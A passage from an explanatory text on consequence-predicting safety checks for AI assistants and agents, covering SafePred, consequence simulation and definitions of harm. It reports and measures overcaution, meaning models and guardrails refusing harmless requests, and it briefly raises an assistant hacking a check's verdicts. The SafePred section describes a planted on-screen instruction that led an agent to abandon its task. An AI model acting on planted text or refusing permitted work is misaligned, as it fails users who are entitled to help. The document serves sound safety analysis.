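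Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks, including traffic, pandemic policy and glucose control. After two rounds of repair, the new policies did substantially better than those from all five alternative methods on three tasks, and matched the best alternative on traffic. One alternative, learning a reward from comparisons alone, needed many more comparisons. The repaired policies also did better than the reference policy on every task, so the method does not have the quantiliser's ceiling.

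These results depend on good judges. The researchers generated the comparisons from the true reward, with random noise, so their simulated judges never systematically favoured a confident tone. With real users, the method could change the reward to favour flattery. There is a proof that once the policy stops changing it will be at least as good as the reference policy, but it assumes judgements without errors. A repaired reward can still fail if it is optimised harder. In the glucose task, training for longer than the repair process had allowed for eventually made the patient's results worse.

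The method replaces the effort of writing a perfect reward with the effort of comparing outcomes, which is considerable for long tasks. One run of the glucose simulation has 5,760 steps, so nobody can compare two runs by reading them. A doctor would need a summary, such as the number of hours the patient spent at a dangerous glucose level. Someone has to choose what the summary includes, and it can leave out something the patient needs, as the original reward did.

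## Building a check that predicts consequences

Most of these restraints and repairs act during training, but a consequence check runs after the assistant has drafted an answer. It predicts what would happen if the assistant sent the answer, so it can stop a harmful answer that a faulty reward taught the assistant to give. Developers can add the check without retraining the model.

### Early checks in software and robots

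In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, the first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how a software agent could obey such a law. Suppose a user tells the agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It could do this by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up. Weld and Etzioni would give it a condition that its actions must never make false, such as "every file is either on the disk or copied to tape". Before the agent adds an action to its plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each condition. If there is a conflict, it has four options:

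1. Add the action anyway if its effect was already true at the start, since it then changes nothing.
2. If the harmful effect occurs only in certain circumstances, make sure those circumstances don't arise.
3. Add a step that makes the action harmless, such as copying the file to tape first.
4. Leave the action out and look for another way to reach the goal.

If there is no other way, the agent refuses the order. Weld and Etzioni also proposed weaker conditions, which require the agent to clean up after itself, but the user's orders override them.

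This agent could predict consequences easily because Weld and Etzioni assumed that it knew everything relevant about the starting situation, that only the agent changed the world, and that every action had exactly the effects listed in its description. An assistant that gives advice about a restaurant can't rely on any of these assumptions.

Twenty years later, *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) described a check that ran simulations. A small wheeled robot, A, had to cross an arena with a virtual hole in it. Another robot, H, stood in for a human and could not detect the hole. Every half second, a simulator tried about 30 possible moves for A and predicted what would happen to both robots over the next 10 seconds. The design rates danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If H would be equally safe whatever A did, A chose among the moves that were safe for itself. Otherwise,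 it chose the move that was least dangerous for H, even at some risk to itself.

When A was alone, it always avoided the hole. When H was heading for the hole, A diverted it in every run by driving into its path. Winfield and colleagues then added a second robot in danger. In 33 runs, A saved at least one of them about 58 per cent of the time, including 9 per cent in which it saved both, and saved neither about 42 per cent of the time. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, describes a run in which A dithered between them until it was too late. This happened because the rule did not rank one robot above the other and A reconsidered its choice every half second. Its predictions were not at fault, since it had detected both dangers. When A did succeed, it was often because small differences in timing had led it to detect one danger first.

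The experiment also made prediction easier than it would be outside a laboratory. A received the location of everything from an external tracking system, and the researchers had programmed the arena into the simulator. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) reports four later experiments with humanoid robots, in which a robot again stood in for the human and the check again prevented harm.

### The parts of a check

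A check starts from a candidate output, such as a draft that encourages the man to put all his savings into his friend's restaurant. For an agent that operates a computer, the candidate would be an action, such as a bank transfer. Some systems produce several candidates at once, so that if the check blocks one, another may pass.

The world model then predicts what would follow. Physics simulators can't predict what will happen to a restaurant or a marriage, so recent systems use a language model to describe the consequences. For this draft, it might predict that the man will invest everything within a month and that the restaurant will probably close before he retires. The designer must choose how far ahead the model looks. A simulation that stops too early misses the hazard, as Winfield points out in *Robots with Internal Models* (2014), while a longer one takes more computing time and can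 slow the robot down.

A judge compares the predicted outcome with a standard of harm. Keeping this step separate from the prediction helps because either can fail without the other. The world model might wrongly predict that the restaurant will survive. Or it might correctly predict that the restaurant will close, but the judge might not count a man losing money he chose to risk as harm, an error that better forecasting would not fix.

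The gate turns the judgement into a decision, usually by blocking any draft whose predicted harm is above a threshold. Winfield argued that adding such a gate can't make a robot less safe. If the gate wrongly blocks a safe action, the robot is only more cautious than it needs to be. If it wrongly passes an unsafe one, the robot does what it would have done without the gate.

This argument holds only if the gate does nothing except remove options, and if doing less is always safe. The first condition doesn't hold for the rescue robot, which will drive into a woman for no reason if it wrongly predicts that she will fall into the hole. The second doesn't hold for an assistant, because blocking an answer about chest pain could keep someone away from a hospital.

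Finally, a revision step either refuses to answer or gives the assistant the harm that the world model predicted and requests a new draft to replace the blocked one. The assistant might then suggest that the man invest only what he could afford to lose, and that he talk to his wife first. The check has to examine the new draft too, since that draft may cause some other harm.

### SafePred

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a check with all these parts for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The check is meant to catch actions that look sensible at first but do damage later. In the paper's example, an agent setting up a programming project changes the version of Python that the whole computer uses. The project now runs, but other software that relied on the old version stops working, and the user may have to reinstall the operating system. A guardrail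 that judges only the current screen and the proposed action would probably let this through.

SafePred's world model is a large language model. For each proposed action, it receives:

- a text description of the current screen
- the action itself
- the user's task
- a set of safety policies
- up to seven of the agent's most recent steps
- the agent's current plan

SafePred returns two predictions in ordinary language. The short-term prediction describes what will change on the screen. The long-term prediction describes the action's effect on the whole task, such as whether it will move the task forward, create obstacles or cause irreversible changes. SafePred does not simulate the steps in between. Chen and colleagues consider long step-by-step simulations unreliable, partly because an attacker could change the situation at any point.

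The same model then lists the policies that the predicted results would violate and explains why. If V is that list, a fixed rule φ (phi) converts it into a risk score r, and the action passes if

r = φ(V) ≤ τ

where τ (tau) is a threshold that the developer sets in advance. If no action passes, the world model tells the agent what it expects to go wrong and suggests an alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes a new action, up to a maximum number of attempts. The published algorithm doesn't specify what the agent should do when it has used them all.

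In one case, a user asked an agent to indent lines 2 to 10 of a program. An attacker had placed text on the screen that ordered the agent to stop, and the agent was about to give up. The world model predicted that giving up would leave the screen unchanged and the task unfinished. It cited two policies, one against obeying planted instructions and one against straying from the user's goal, and gave a risk score of 0.8. It then advised the agent to ignore the message, select the lines and press Tab.

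Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the world model. WASP tests whether agents on websites obey planted instructions. OS-Harm includes similar attacks, plus tasks in which an agent can do harm through its own mistakes. HarmonyGuard, in the table below, is an earlier guardrail that checks actions against policies without predicting their consequences.

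| Protection | OS-Harm: policies followed | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: policies followed | WASP: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

General safety instructions made the agent safer but less useful, while SafePred improved both safety and usefulness. These results support the system as a whole, but they are weaker evidence for long-term prediction, which was the reason for building it. OS-Harm had 44 tasks with long-term risks, such as changing file permissions or disk partitions. The agent violated a policy in three of them without protection, three with HarmonyGuard, and none with SafePred. When Chen and colleagues removed long-term prediction from SafePred, the violations in three tasks came back.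 This is the pattern we would expect if long-term prediction helps, but it rests on only three tasks.

The effect on usefulness in these 44 tasks was even smaller. The paper's other results imply that the agent completed about 11 of them (25 per cent) with SafePred, compared with 10 without it. The paper reports 35 per cent for these tasks with SafePred, but that is the figure for the whole benchmark.

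Much of SafePred's benefit seems to come from its feedback to the agent. Without the warning about what would go wrong, the agent completed only 7 of the 44 tasks. SafePred was much better than HarmonyGuard at getting the agent to finish its work, but prediction made it only slightly better at spotting bad actions. When Chen and colleagues had guardrails label recorded steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6 per cent of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5 per cent.

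SafePred also depends on having good policies. In these tests, its policies came from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so someone had already defined what counted as a violation. Chen and colleagues found that vague policies led to mistakes even when the prediction was accurate. If the man told an agent to transfer all his savings to his friend, the transfer would complete the task. SafePred might well predict that he couldn't get the money back, but it would block the transfer only if a policy covered the case.

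A check on single actions can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Each evening's conversation with the lonely user may be harmless, and a record of seven steps would not show that she had stopped calling her friends. In an older proposal, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, Hibbard suggests testing the whole system by running a proposed AI design in a simulated world. Its designers could then explore the resulting future, for example by looking at statistics on people's wealth and health. The simulation has to finish before anyone looks at it, so that the simulated AI cannot bargain with its viewers. Hibbard didn't claim that the simulations would be accurate, and he left open how to make them computationally feasible.

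### Simulating how advice spreads

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, try to predict what would happen in society if people acted on a language model's advice. Given a user's question and the model's draft answer, a language model lists events that the answer could cause, then events that each of those could cause, and so on. It labels each event with a likelihood, a severity and a timescale (days, months or years). The search stops at a set depth, or when every event at the latest level is unlikely.

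Suppose the assistant praised restaurant plans to everyone who asked. Part of the result might look like this invented example.

| Event | Caused by | Likelihood | Time | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many users put their savings into restaurants | The advice | High | Months | Medium |
| Many of the restaurants close | The investments | High | Years | High |
| Families lose money they needed for retirement | The closures | High | Years | High |
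| Banks lend less to new restaurants | The closures | Low | Years | Medium |

The method ranks the events by likelihood and severity and keeps the top few. A language model then lists the groups each event would affect, such as the investors' spouses or the restaurants' staff, and describes their likely concerns. The original model uses this feedback to rewrite its answer, and the process can repeat.

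The likelihood labels are easy to misread because each one applies only if the earlier events have happened. If "high" means 80 per cent, the probability that families lose their retirement money is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. After six such steps, the probability is about 26 per cent. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't model these uncertainties properly. The search also grows quickly, since three new events for each earlier one add up to 120 events over four levels.

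The simulating model doesn't need good values to predict events, which Sun and colleagues regard as an advantage. But the same model also rates how severe the events are, which is a judgement about harm. If it gave a low rating to the loss of someone's savings, the event might never reach the revision step.

They tested the method with two models writing the answers, the open model Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini predicted the consequences in both cases. GPT-4o then compared the revised answers with answers from other methods, on 100 questions from each of three safety benchmarks. The results below compare the method with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers.

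| Benchmark | Wizard-Vicuna: wins | Wizard-Vicuna: losses | GPT-4o-mini: wins | GPT-4o-mini: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 92% | 2% | 99% | 0% |
| SafeRLHF | 76% | 14% | 61% | 18% |
| WildGuardMix | 54% | 25% | 50% | 39% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The method did worst on WildGuardMix, where some harmful requests are hidden inside long stories, and Sun and colleagues think the stories interfered with the predictions.

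They also wrote a new test of 100 questions that look harmless but could lead to indirect harm, in areas such as education, work and relationships. A model had to recognise the danger, and simulating the consequences improved results by more than 20 per cent. A language model proposed long-term consequences for each question, and human annotators used these, along with their own knowledge, to decide on the correct label. This may favour the simulation method, which produces similar chains of consequences.

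A win means that GPT-4o chose one text over another, and it might choose an answer simply because it discusses consequences. Nobody followed the advice, so none of these figures measures effects on people, and it is unknown whether the predicted events would have occurred. AdvBench consists of openly harmful requests, which a model can recognise without predicting consequences years ahead.

The test that comes closest to using a real outcome is a reconstruction of the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Sun and colleagues asked the model for help with software that would detect an emissions test and temporarily adjust the engine to pass it. The first answer gave instructions. The simulation predicted an official investigation and a public outcry, and the revised answer advised strongly against the plan. Sun and colleagues had removed names and dates so that the model wouldn't recognise the case.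 But its training data probably included coverage of the scandal, which it could have drawn on anyway, so this is weak evidence that it can predict events that haven't happened yet.

Of the errors Sun and colleagues found in the simulated chains, nearly 72 per cent were causal, meaning that one event would not plausibly have caused the next. This figure doesn't measure how often the chains were wrong. Even a correct prediction may not improve the answer. When someone asked how long his cousin should wait in the car during a robbery, the simulation described the consequences well. The revised answer contained an appeal to reconsider, followed by advice to keep the wait as short as possible.

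### Predicting harm or predicting approval

A check could predict what a sensible person would think of an answer rather than what the answer would cause. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building agents on this principle. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent called Arthur and his human overseer, Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, so he can oversee many agents at once. Arthur can also predict the rating Hugh would give if he had assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight.

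The main attraction is that a slightly wrong specification should do less harm. An agent with a flawed goal may pursue it forcefully and hide the problem, whereas if Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does a mediocre job and someone will probably notice. The developers also don't have to define harm in advance, since Arthur will do whatever Hugh would approve of in a new situation.

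But Arthur does something only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so he can't use an insight that Hugh would fail to appreciate, and he wouldn't avoid a harm that Hugh would overlook. An agent that maximises approval may also find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. Arbital suggests making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too, so that he would never look for such mistakes, but leaves open whether anyone can build an intelligent agent that way.

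The ratings also have to reflect how bad each outcome would be. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse under him, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour only 0.01. If Hugh still rates the best action 1 but rates a collapse −100 and a needless detour 0.9, crossing falls to −0.01 and the detour rises to about 0.90. A check on advice about chest pain would need ratings of this kind, because chest pain is rarely a heart attack but can be fatal when it is.

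The choice depends mainly on whether the overseer or the world model is better at predicting problems. For the marriage question, Hugh's considered opinion may be more reliable than any forecast of the next five years. But when an agent is about to change a computer's version of Python, Hugh may not know what will break. A developer can combine the two by first predicting the consequences and then predicting how Hugh would judge them.

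### A separate checker or the model's own reasoning

A company could have the assistant itself think about consequences before it answers, without a separate checker. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* that models often react to wording rather than consequences. A model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program. But when asked how to rob a bank in a video game, it may give details that would work in a real bank.

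Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 600 requests that separates alarming wording from harmful results. It covers 15 topics, including gene editing, lockpicking and anonymous payments. The hard requests are harmful ones in innocent wording and harmless ones in alarming wording. The 12 models they compared tended to do well on one kind and badly on the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 18 per cent of the disguised harmful requests but refused 65 per cent of the harmless ones. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, the figures were 84 and 9 per cent.

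Asking a model to consider consequences already helps somewhat. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, persuasive rewording of harmful requests succeeded 73 per cent of the time with no added prompt, 35 per cent with a prompt about safety and 27 per cent with a prompt about consequences. Both prompts also led the model to answer fewer harmless requests. It answered 66 per cent of them with neither prompt, 50 per cent with the consequences prompt and 46 per cent with the safety prompt. The safety prompt worked slightly better against two other kinds of attack.

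Wu and colleagues then trained models to reason this way. A larger model wrote answers that worked through the consequences of each request, and an automated filter removed requests for which that model had written no safe answer, leaving 4,000 training examples. For comparison, they trained some copies on answers with general safety reasoning and others on the same answers with the reasoning removed. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the two hard kinds of request.

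| Training | Answers disguised harmful requests | Refuses alarming but harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 26.0% |
| Answers without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% |
| General safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% |
| Consequence reasoning | 16.7% | 53.2% |

Consequence reasoning gave the best balance of the three kinds of training, but the model still refused twice as many harmless requests as before. Mistral-7B, another small model, went from refusing 17 per cent of them to 51 per cent. Wu and colleagues say the training reduces over-refusal. It did for Qwen2.5-7B on a different test, where the share of harmless requests the model answered rose from 66 to 71 per cent, but on their own benchmark it did so only in comparison with other safety training. If refusing a harmless request is as bad as answering a harmful one, consequence training would reduce Qwen2.5-7B's total errors only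 if more than about 38 per cent of these difficult requests were harmful. The share is probably far lower for an ordinary assistant.

They also found that a simple classifier reading the activity in the model's middle layers could distinguish harmful from harmless results almost perfectly, even when the wording was misleading. The distinction became less clear in later layers, and the model's answers often didn't reflect it. This is a small example of the gap between what a model represents internally and what it does. A separate checker might help with that gap, because it is asked about the harm directly and nothing else in the conversation depends on its answer.

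A separate checker also has practical advantages, because a developer can test it alone, replace it, or use a model from another company, as Chen and colleagues did. But it receives only what the developer passes to it, whereas the assistant can use the whole conversation. An explicit check can still help when one model does both jobs. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini improved its own answers this way. They suggest that the gain on SafeRLHF was smaller because GPT-4o-mini already had more knowledge of likely consequences. However, a checker that shares the assistant's blind spots will overlook the same harms.

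### Checking every answer or training the habit in

Running a full simulation for every answer is slow, and even SafePred's simpler predictions nearly doubled the number of tokens (pieces of text) the agent processed. Sun and colleagues therefore also used their simulation to produce training data. They ran it on 12,000 prompts and trained the model to prefer its revised answers to its original ones, so it no longer needed a simulation to answer. The retrained model won more comparisons than it lost against models trained on other kinds of feedback, although 61 per cent of its comparisons with one of them on AdvBench were ties.

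Developers can also use a smaller model as the checker, which takes less compute. Chen and colleagues trained one, SafePred-8B, on about 1,400 predictions from larger models. It raised the share of OS-Harm tasks in which the agent followed the policies from 87 to 94 per cent, but the share the agent completed rose only from 22 to 23 per cent. SafePred-8B had therefore learned to make the agent safer, but not to give advice that helped it finish tasks. Its training examples also came from OS-Harm, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

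Training suits harms that recur in similar forms, such as praise for risky investments, while a check run at the time of the answer suits unusual cases and is easier to update. If the company learned of a new kind of fraud, it could add a policy to the check that day, whereas training the model to handle it would require more examples and another round of training. The company could also reserve long simulations for answers about money, health or people outside the conversation. Winfield similarly suggested that a robot's simulator start only when its sensors pick up a possible hazard.

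Another drawback of training on a check's verdicts is that they become a reward the assistant may learn to hack. If the company uses one check in training, it should screen finished answers with another, preferably one that uses a different world model and played no part in the training.

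## Deciding what the check should refuse

Even if the world model predicted outcomes perfectly, the company would still have to decide which outcomes count as harm and how much risk to accept. Suppose the company knows that some of the women who describe a tight chest and read the assistant's draft will die of a heart attack. Whether the draft harmed them depends on what would have happened without it.

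### Silence, usual practice and the best available help

Harm is a comparison between what happens and some alternative, called the baseline. Suppose that 10,000 women describe the same symptom and 200 of them are having a heart attack (both figures are invented). For simplicity, suppose also that timely treatment always saves them and that they die without it. The draft lists some common causes and suggests seeing a doctor if the tightness continues.

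| What the women get | Heart attacks treated in time | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 100 | 100 |
| The draft | 120 | 80 |
| Usual practice (a nurse on a telephone line) | 180 | 20 |
| Best available help (a doctor sees them at once) | 200 | 0 |

The draft saves 20 more lives than silence would, but 60 fewer than usual practice and 80 fewer than the best available help. A gate that could only send or refuse a draft, and used usual practice as its baseline, would block this one as harmful. The women would then get no answer, and 20 more of them would die than if the gate had sent the draft.

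These baselines suit different decisions. The company should decide whether to send a draft or refuse by comparing the draft with what the user will have if the assistant refuses, which may be nothing, a web search or a friend's opinion. It can use the higher baselines to judge whether the draft needs more work. Silence is a poor standard for the product as a whole, because advice only slightly better than nothing would pass. The standard could also become easier to meet if people came to rely on assistants and the telephone lines closed for lack of callers.

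### Counting the people an average hides

The 20 lives saved are a net figure. The draft may have sent 30 women to hospital who would have stayed at home, and reassured 10 who would have gone. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm so that those 10 count. For each person, they compare how well things turn out after the action with how well they would have turned out after a default action:

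harm = max(0, U(default) − U(action))

Benefit uses the same formula with the two terms swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the average gain over the default, which here is 30 − 10 = 20.

The main example Richens and colleagues give is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both have a survival rate of 80 per cent, so a system that considers only survival would rank them equally. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it, 10 per cent of the total. Richens and colleagues propose that a system maximise U − λ · harm, where λ > 0 is here the extra weight given to harm. The system would then choose Treatment 1, as they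 say doctors do.

Richens and colleagues applied the same method to a model of trial data on the drug aripiprazole and found that a dose below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the benefit.

Aversion to harm also differs from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, an assistant manages Alice's investment and can multiply it, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds a certain $10. A system that penalizes variable returns never chooses the trade, however large the penalty. It may even cancel the investment, because it counts ordinary market swings as effects of its own actions. A system that penalizes harm never lowers her expected return. For the man with the restaurant plan, a check that treated risk as harm might block any advice that left him exposed to an ordinary risk he had chosen.

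Nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. A trial of Treatment 2 would show survival rates of 50 per cent without it and 80 per cent with it. Those figures fit any harm rate from 0 to 20 per cent. The rate is 0 per cent if the drug kills only patients who would have died anyway, and 20 per cent if it kills only patients who would have lived. The figure of 10 per cent assumes that the drug's effect is independent of the disease. A check for counterfactual harm therefore relies on a causal model that outcome data alone cannot confirm.

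### A default outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to using a default action. Suppose a doctor follows standard practice and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If standard practice is the default, the doctor took the default action, so the formula gives a harm of zero. Yet the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues would answer that the wording of the question implies a comparison with no treatment, but someone has to notice that and change the baseline.

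Beckers and colleagues use a default level of welfare instead. An action harms a person if she ends up below that level and if choosing the action over some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. The default depends on what people are entitled to expect. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who depends on tips, but merely fails to benefit a waiter in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

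Their definition of a cause also handles a case that simply comparing the assistant's answer with silence gets wrong. Suppose the assistant talks the man into investing his savings and he loses them, but his friend would have talked him into it the next day anyway. He would have lost the money either way, so the comparison shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues allow some of the actual facts to stay fixed, such as that the friend never persuaded him. With that fixed, he would have kept his savings if the assistant had said nothing, so the assistant caused the loss. Otherwise, a check could excuse almost any answer on the grounds that the user would have heard it elsewhere.

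The verdict also depends on which alternatives are available. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a fence, injuring its driver, Bob. They say that the self-driving car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have injured him more severely. Bob replies that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding that option makes the injury a strict harm. Similarly, a company that lets its gate only send or refuse answers can excuse a poor answer that a revision would have improved.

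*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) extends the definition to amounts of harm. Harm is how far the actual outcome falls below the default or the best outcome an alternative would have caused, whichever is lower. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable at a welfare of 0.5, while surgery would restore her to 1 but has a 10 per cent chance of killing her, and death has a welfare of 0. If the default is full health, medication does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1. If she has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery does an expected harm of 0.05. Changing the default therefore makes medication the less harmful choice instead of surgery, even though the possible outcomes of each treatment are the same.

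### The harm of refusing

The two definitions also give different results for the treatments. If the default is a cure, Beckers and colleagues calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent, rather than 0 and 10 per cent. The 16 per cent are patients who die after Treatment 1 but would have survived with Treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody causes no harm, and would seem preferable to one who uses Treatment 2 and saves far more people.

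Richens and colleagues partly avoid this by weighing harm against survival instead of minimising harm alone. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so Treatment 2 is better as long as λ is below 3. But they also consider a λ of 100 when choosing drug doses, arguing that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm. With that value, if Treatment 2 were the only treatment available, the system would choose no treatment and half the patients would die.

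A consequence check can make the same mistake about the woman with chest pain. In the table above, refusing leads to more deaths than sending a mediocre answer, but a check that measures harm relative to silence always scores refusal as harmless. Companies also have a reason to overlook these deaths. A user who follows bad advice may complain or sue, and the transcript will show what went wrong, whereas the transcript looks cautious if she gets no answer and waits until morning.

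The remedy is to make the check predict what happens after a refusal, just as it does for a draft. The check then has to compare refusing with the other options instead of refusing whenever they look doubtful.

### A list of protected rights

Some harms are easier to recognise without a measure of welfare. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose that AI systems should respect people's negative rights, which protect them from interference. Examples are the rights to life, to property and not to be tortured. An action complies if a designated court or similar body would rule that it does. The check therefore has to predict that ruling, and could learn to do so from case law and other human judgements.

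The main attraction of the list is that most countries already agree on protecting life and property, whatever their reasons. Courts also have long experience of applying general words to particular cases. The list would protect the wife's right to her half of the savings, which a sum of welfare ignores.

Almost every action carries some risk of violating a right, so Bajgar and Horenovsky don't treat rights as absolute when outcomes are uncertain. They would block actions above an extremely low but non-zero probability of violation, and discourage the rest with a penalty that grows with the severity of the violation. If the reward for a task can never exceed R, and the system should respect a right whenever the probability of violating it is at least p, they set the penalty at R/p. For R = 100 and p = 0.1 per cent, the penalty is 100,000, so a 0.1 per cent risk cancels out the largest possible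 reward. This method fails if the reward has no upper limit.

Bajgar and Horenovsky intend the list as a minimum, and it leaves out much that matters for an advice assistant. A man who freely invests his savings on bad advice and a lonely user who gradually stops seeing her friends have probably not had their rights violated. Refusing to discuss chest pain doesn't violate a negative right either, because negative rights rarely require anyone to help. The list works best as a set of firm limits, and the company still needs a measure of welfare to judge the behavior those limits allow.

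### Two rules for refusing

Once the company has a standard of harm, it could refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds a limit, or whenever expected harm exceeds expected benefit. These two rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same woman.

Suppose again that 2 per cent of women with her symptoms are having a heart attack, and that half of these women would go to hospital if the assistant said nothing. In one draft the assistant tells her to go immediately, and in another it tells her that the cause is probably a strained muscle and that she should rest. Suppose also that everyone follows the advice, and that a needless night in hospital counts as a harm of 1 and a death as 1,000.

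| Draft | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Refuse above a 5% chance of harm | Refuse if harm exceeds benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to hospital now | 49% | 0.49 | 10 | Refuse | Send |
| Rest at home | 1% | 10 | 0.49 | Send | Refuse |

The limit gets both drafts wrong because it counts a wasted night the same as a death. The company can fix this by setting a separate limit for each severity of harm, such as 0.1 per cent for death or lasting injury. The check would then block the advice to rest and allow the advice to go to hospital.

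Weighing harm against benefit handles severity automatically, but it lets a large gain for the husband and his friend outweigh the wife's loss. It also needs an estimate of benefit, and if that comes from the same ratings that trained the assistant, any flattery those ratings reward will count in the draft's favour. A sensible compromise is to set strict limits for death, serious injury and harm to people outside the conversation, and to weigh other harms against benefit, with some extra weight on harm.

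### The worst estimate among plausible theories

Both rules need a probability, which the world model may get wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research plan for a guardrail called Scientist AI, a system trained to explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use them to calculate the probability of an answer to a question. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability of various harms from a proposed action and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit set by people.

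If several theories fit the data, the guardrail could average their estimates of harm or act on the highest one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the choice by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can overrule that member. If the committee instead acts on its highest estimate of harm, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate.

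Some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to consider. One of the paper's rules keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. Suppose the friend's restaurant is either a sound business (60 per cent likely), with a 5 per cent chance that the man loses his savings; an ordinary one (30 per cent likely), with a 20 per cent chance of that loss; or a front for the friend's hidden debts (10 per cent likely), with a 90 per cent chance. The average risk is 18 per cent, but the highest risk among the theories kept depends on α.

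| α | Theories considered | Worst estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Sound business | 5% |
| 0.2 | Sound or ordinary business | 20% |
| 0.05 | All three | 90% |

With a limit of 25 per cent, only the most cautious setting would block encouragement to invest. Blocking it over a theory that is 90 per cent likely to be false may seem excessive, but it also suggests that it would be useful to check whether the friend is in debt.

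Let P be the probability the guardrail assigns to the true theory before receiving any data. If α is less than δ × P, the rule guarantees that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the worst estimate. This requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start, which is a demanding assumption for any model of restaurants or marriages.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. There were ten actions and 1,024 theories about their rewards. Each run lasted up to 25 steps, but if a reward was too high, the bandit exploded and the run ended. This imitated a conflict between profit and safety. The researchers did 10,000 runs for each guardrail and compared several limits on the estimated risk.

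When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. It usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50 per cent. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories.

The guarantee is hard to use here. Each theory started with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so 95 per cent confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and at values that low the guardrail blocked nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. A company with such a guardrail would be tempted to raise α until its assistant became useful, and would then lose the guarantee.

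Refusing also did little harm in the bandit, since an agent with no permitted action stopped and lost some reward. For the woman with chest pain, the worst plausible theory is that she is having a heart attack, in which case refusing is dangerous too. A guardrail that applied the worst case to answers but not to refusals would favour refusing even when refusing was more likely to kill her.

### Rare harms and repeated risks

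Even a fairly accurate check refuses many harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 requests would lead to a harmful answer. The check catches 90 per cent of harmful answers (its recall) and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 18 | 2 |
| Harmless answers | about 200 | about 9,780 |

Only about 8 per cent of the blocked answers were harmful, so the check refuses about 11 people needlessly for every harm it catches. That may be a good trade-off if the harm is death and each needless refusal delays someone by a minute. It is a poor one if the harm is a bad restaurant recommendation, or if some of the 200 people refused needlessly had a tight chest. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.2 per cent would prevent about 180 needless refusals, whereas raising recall to 100 per cent would catch only 2 more harms.

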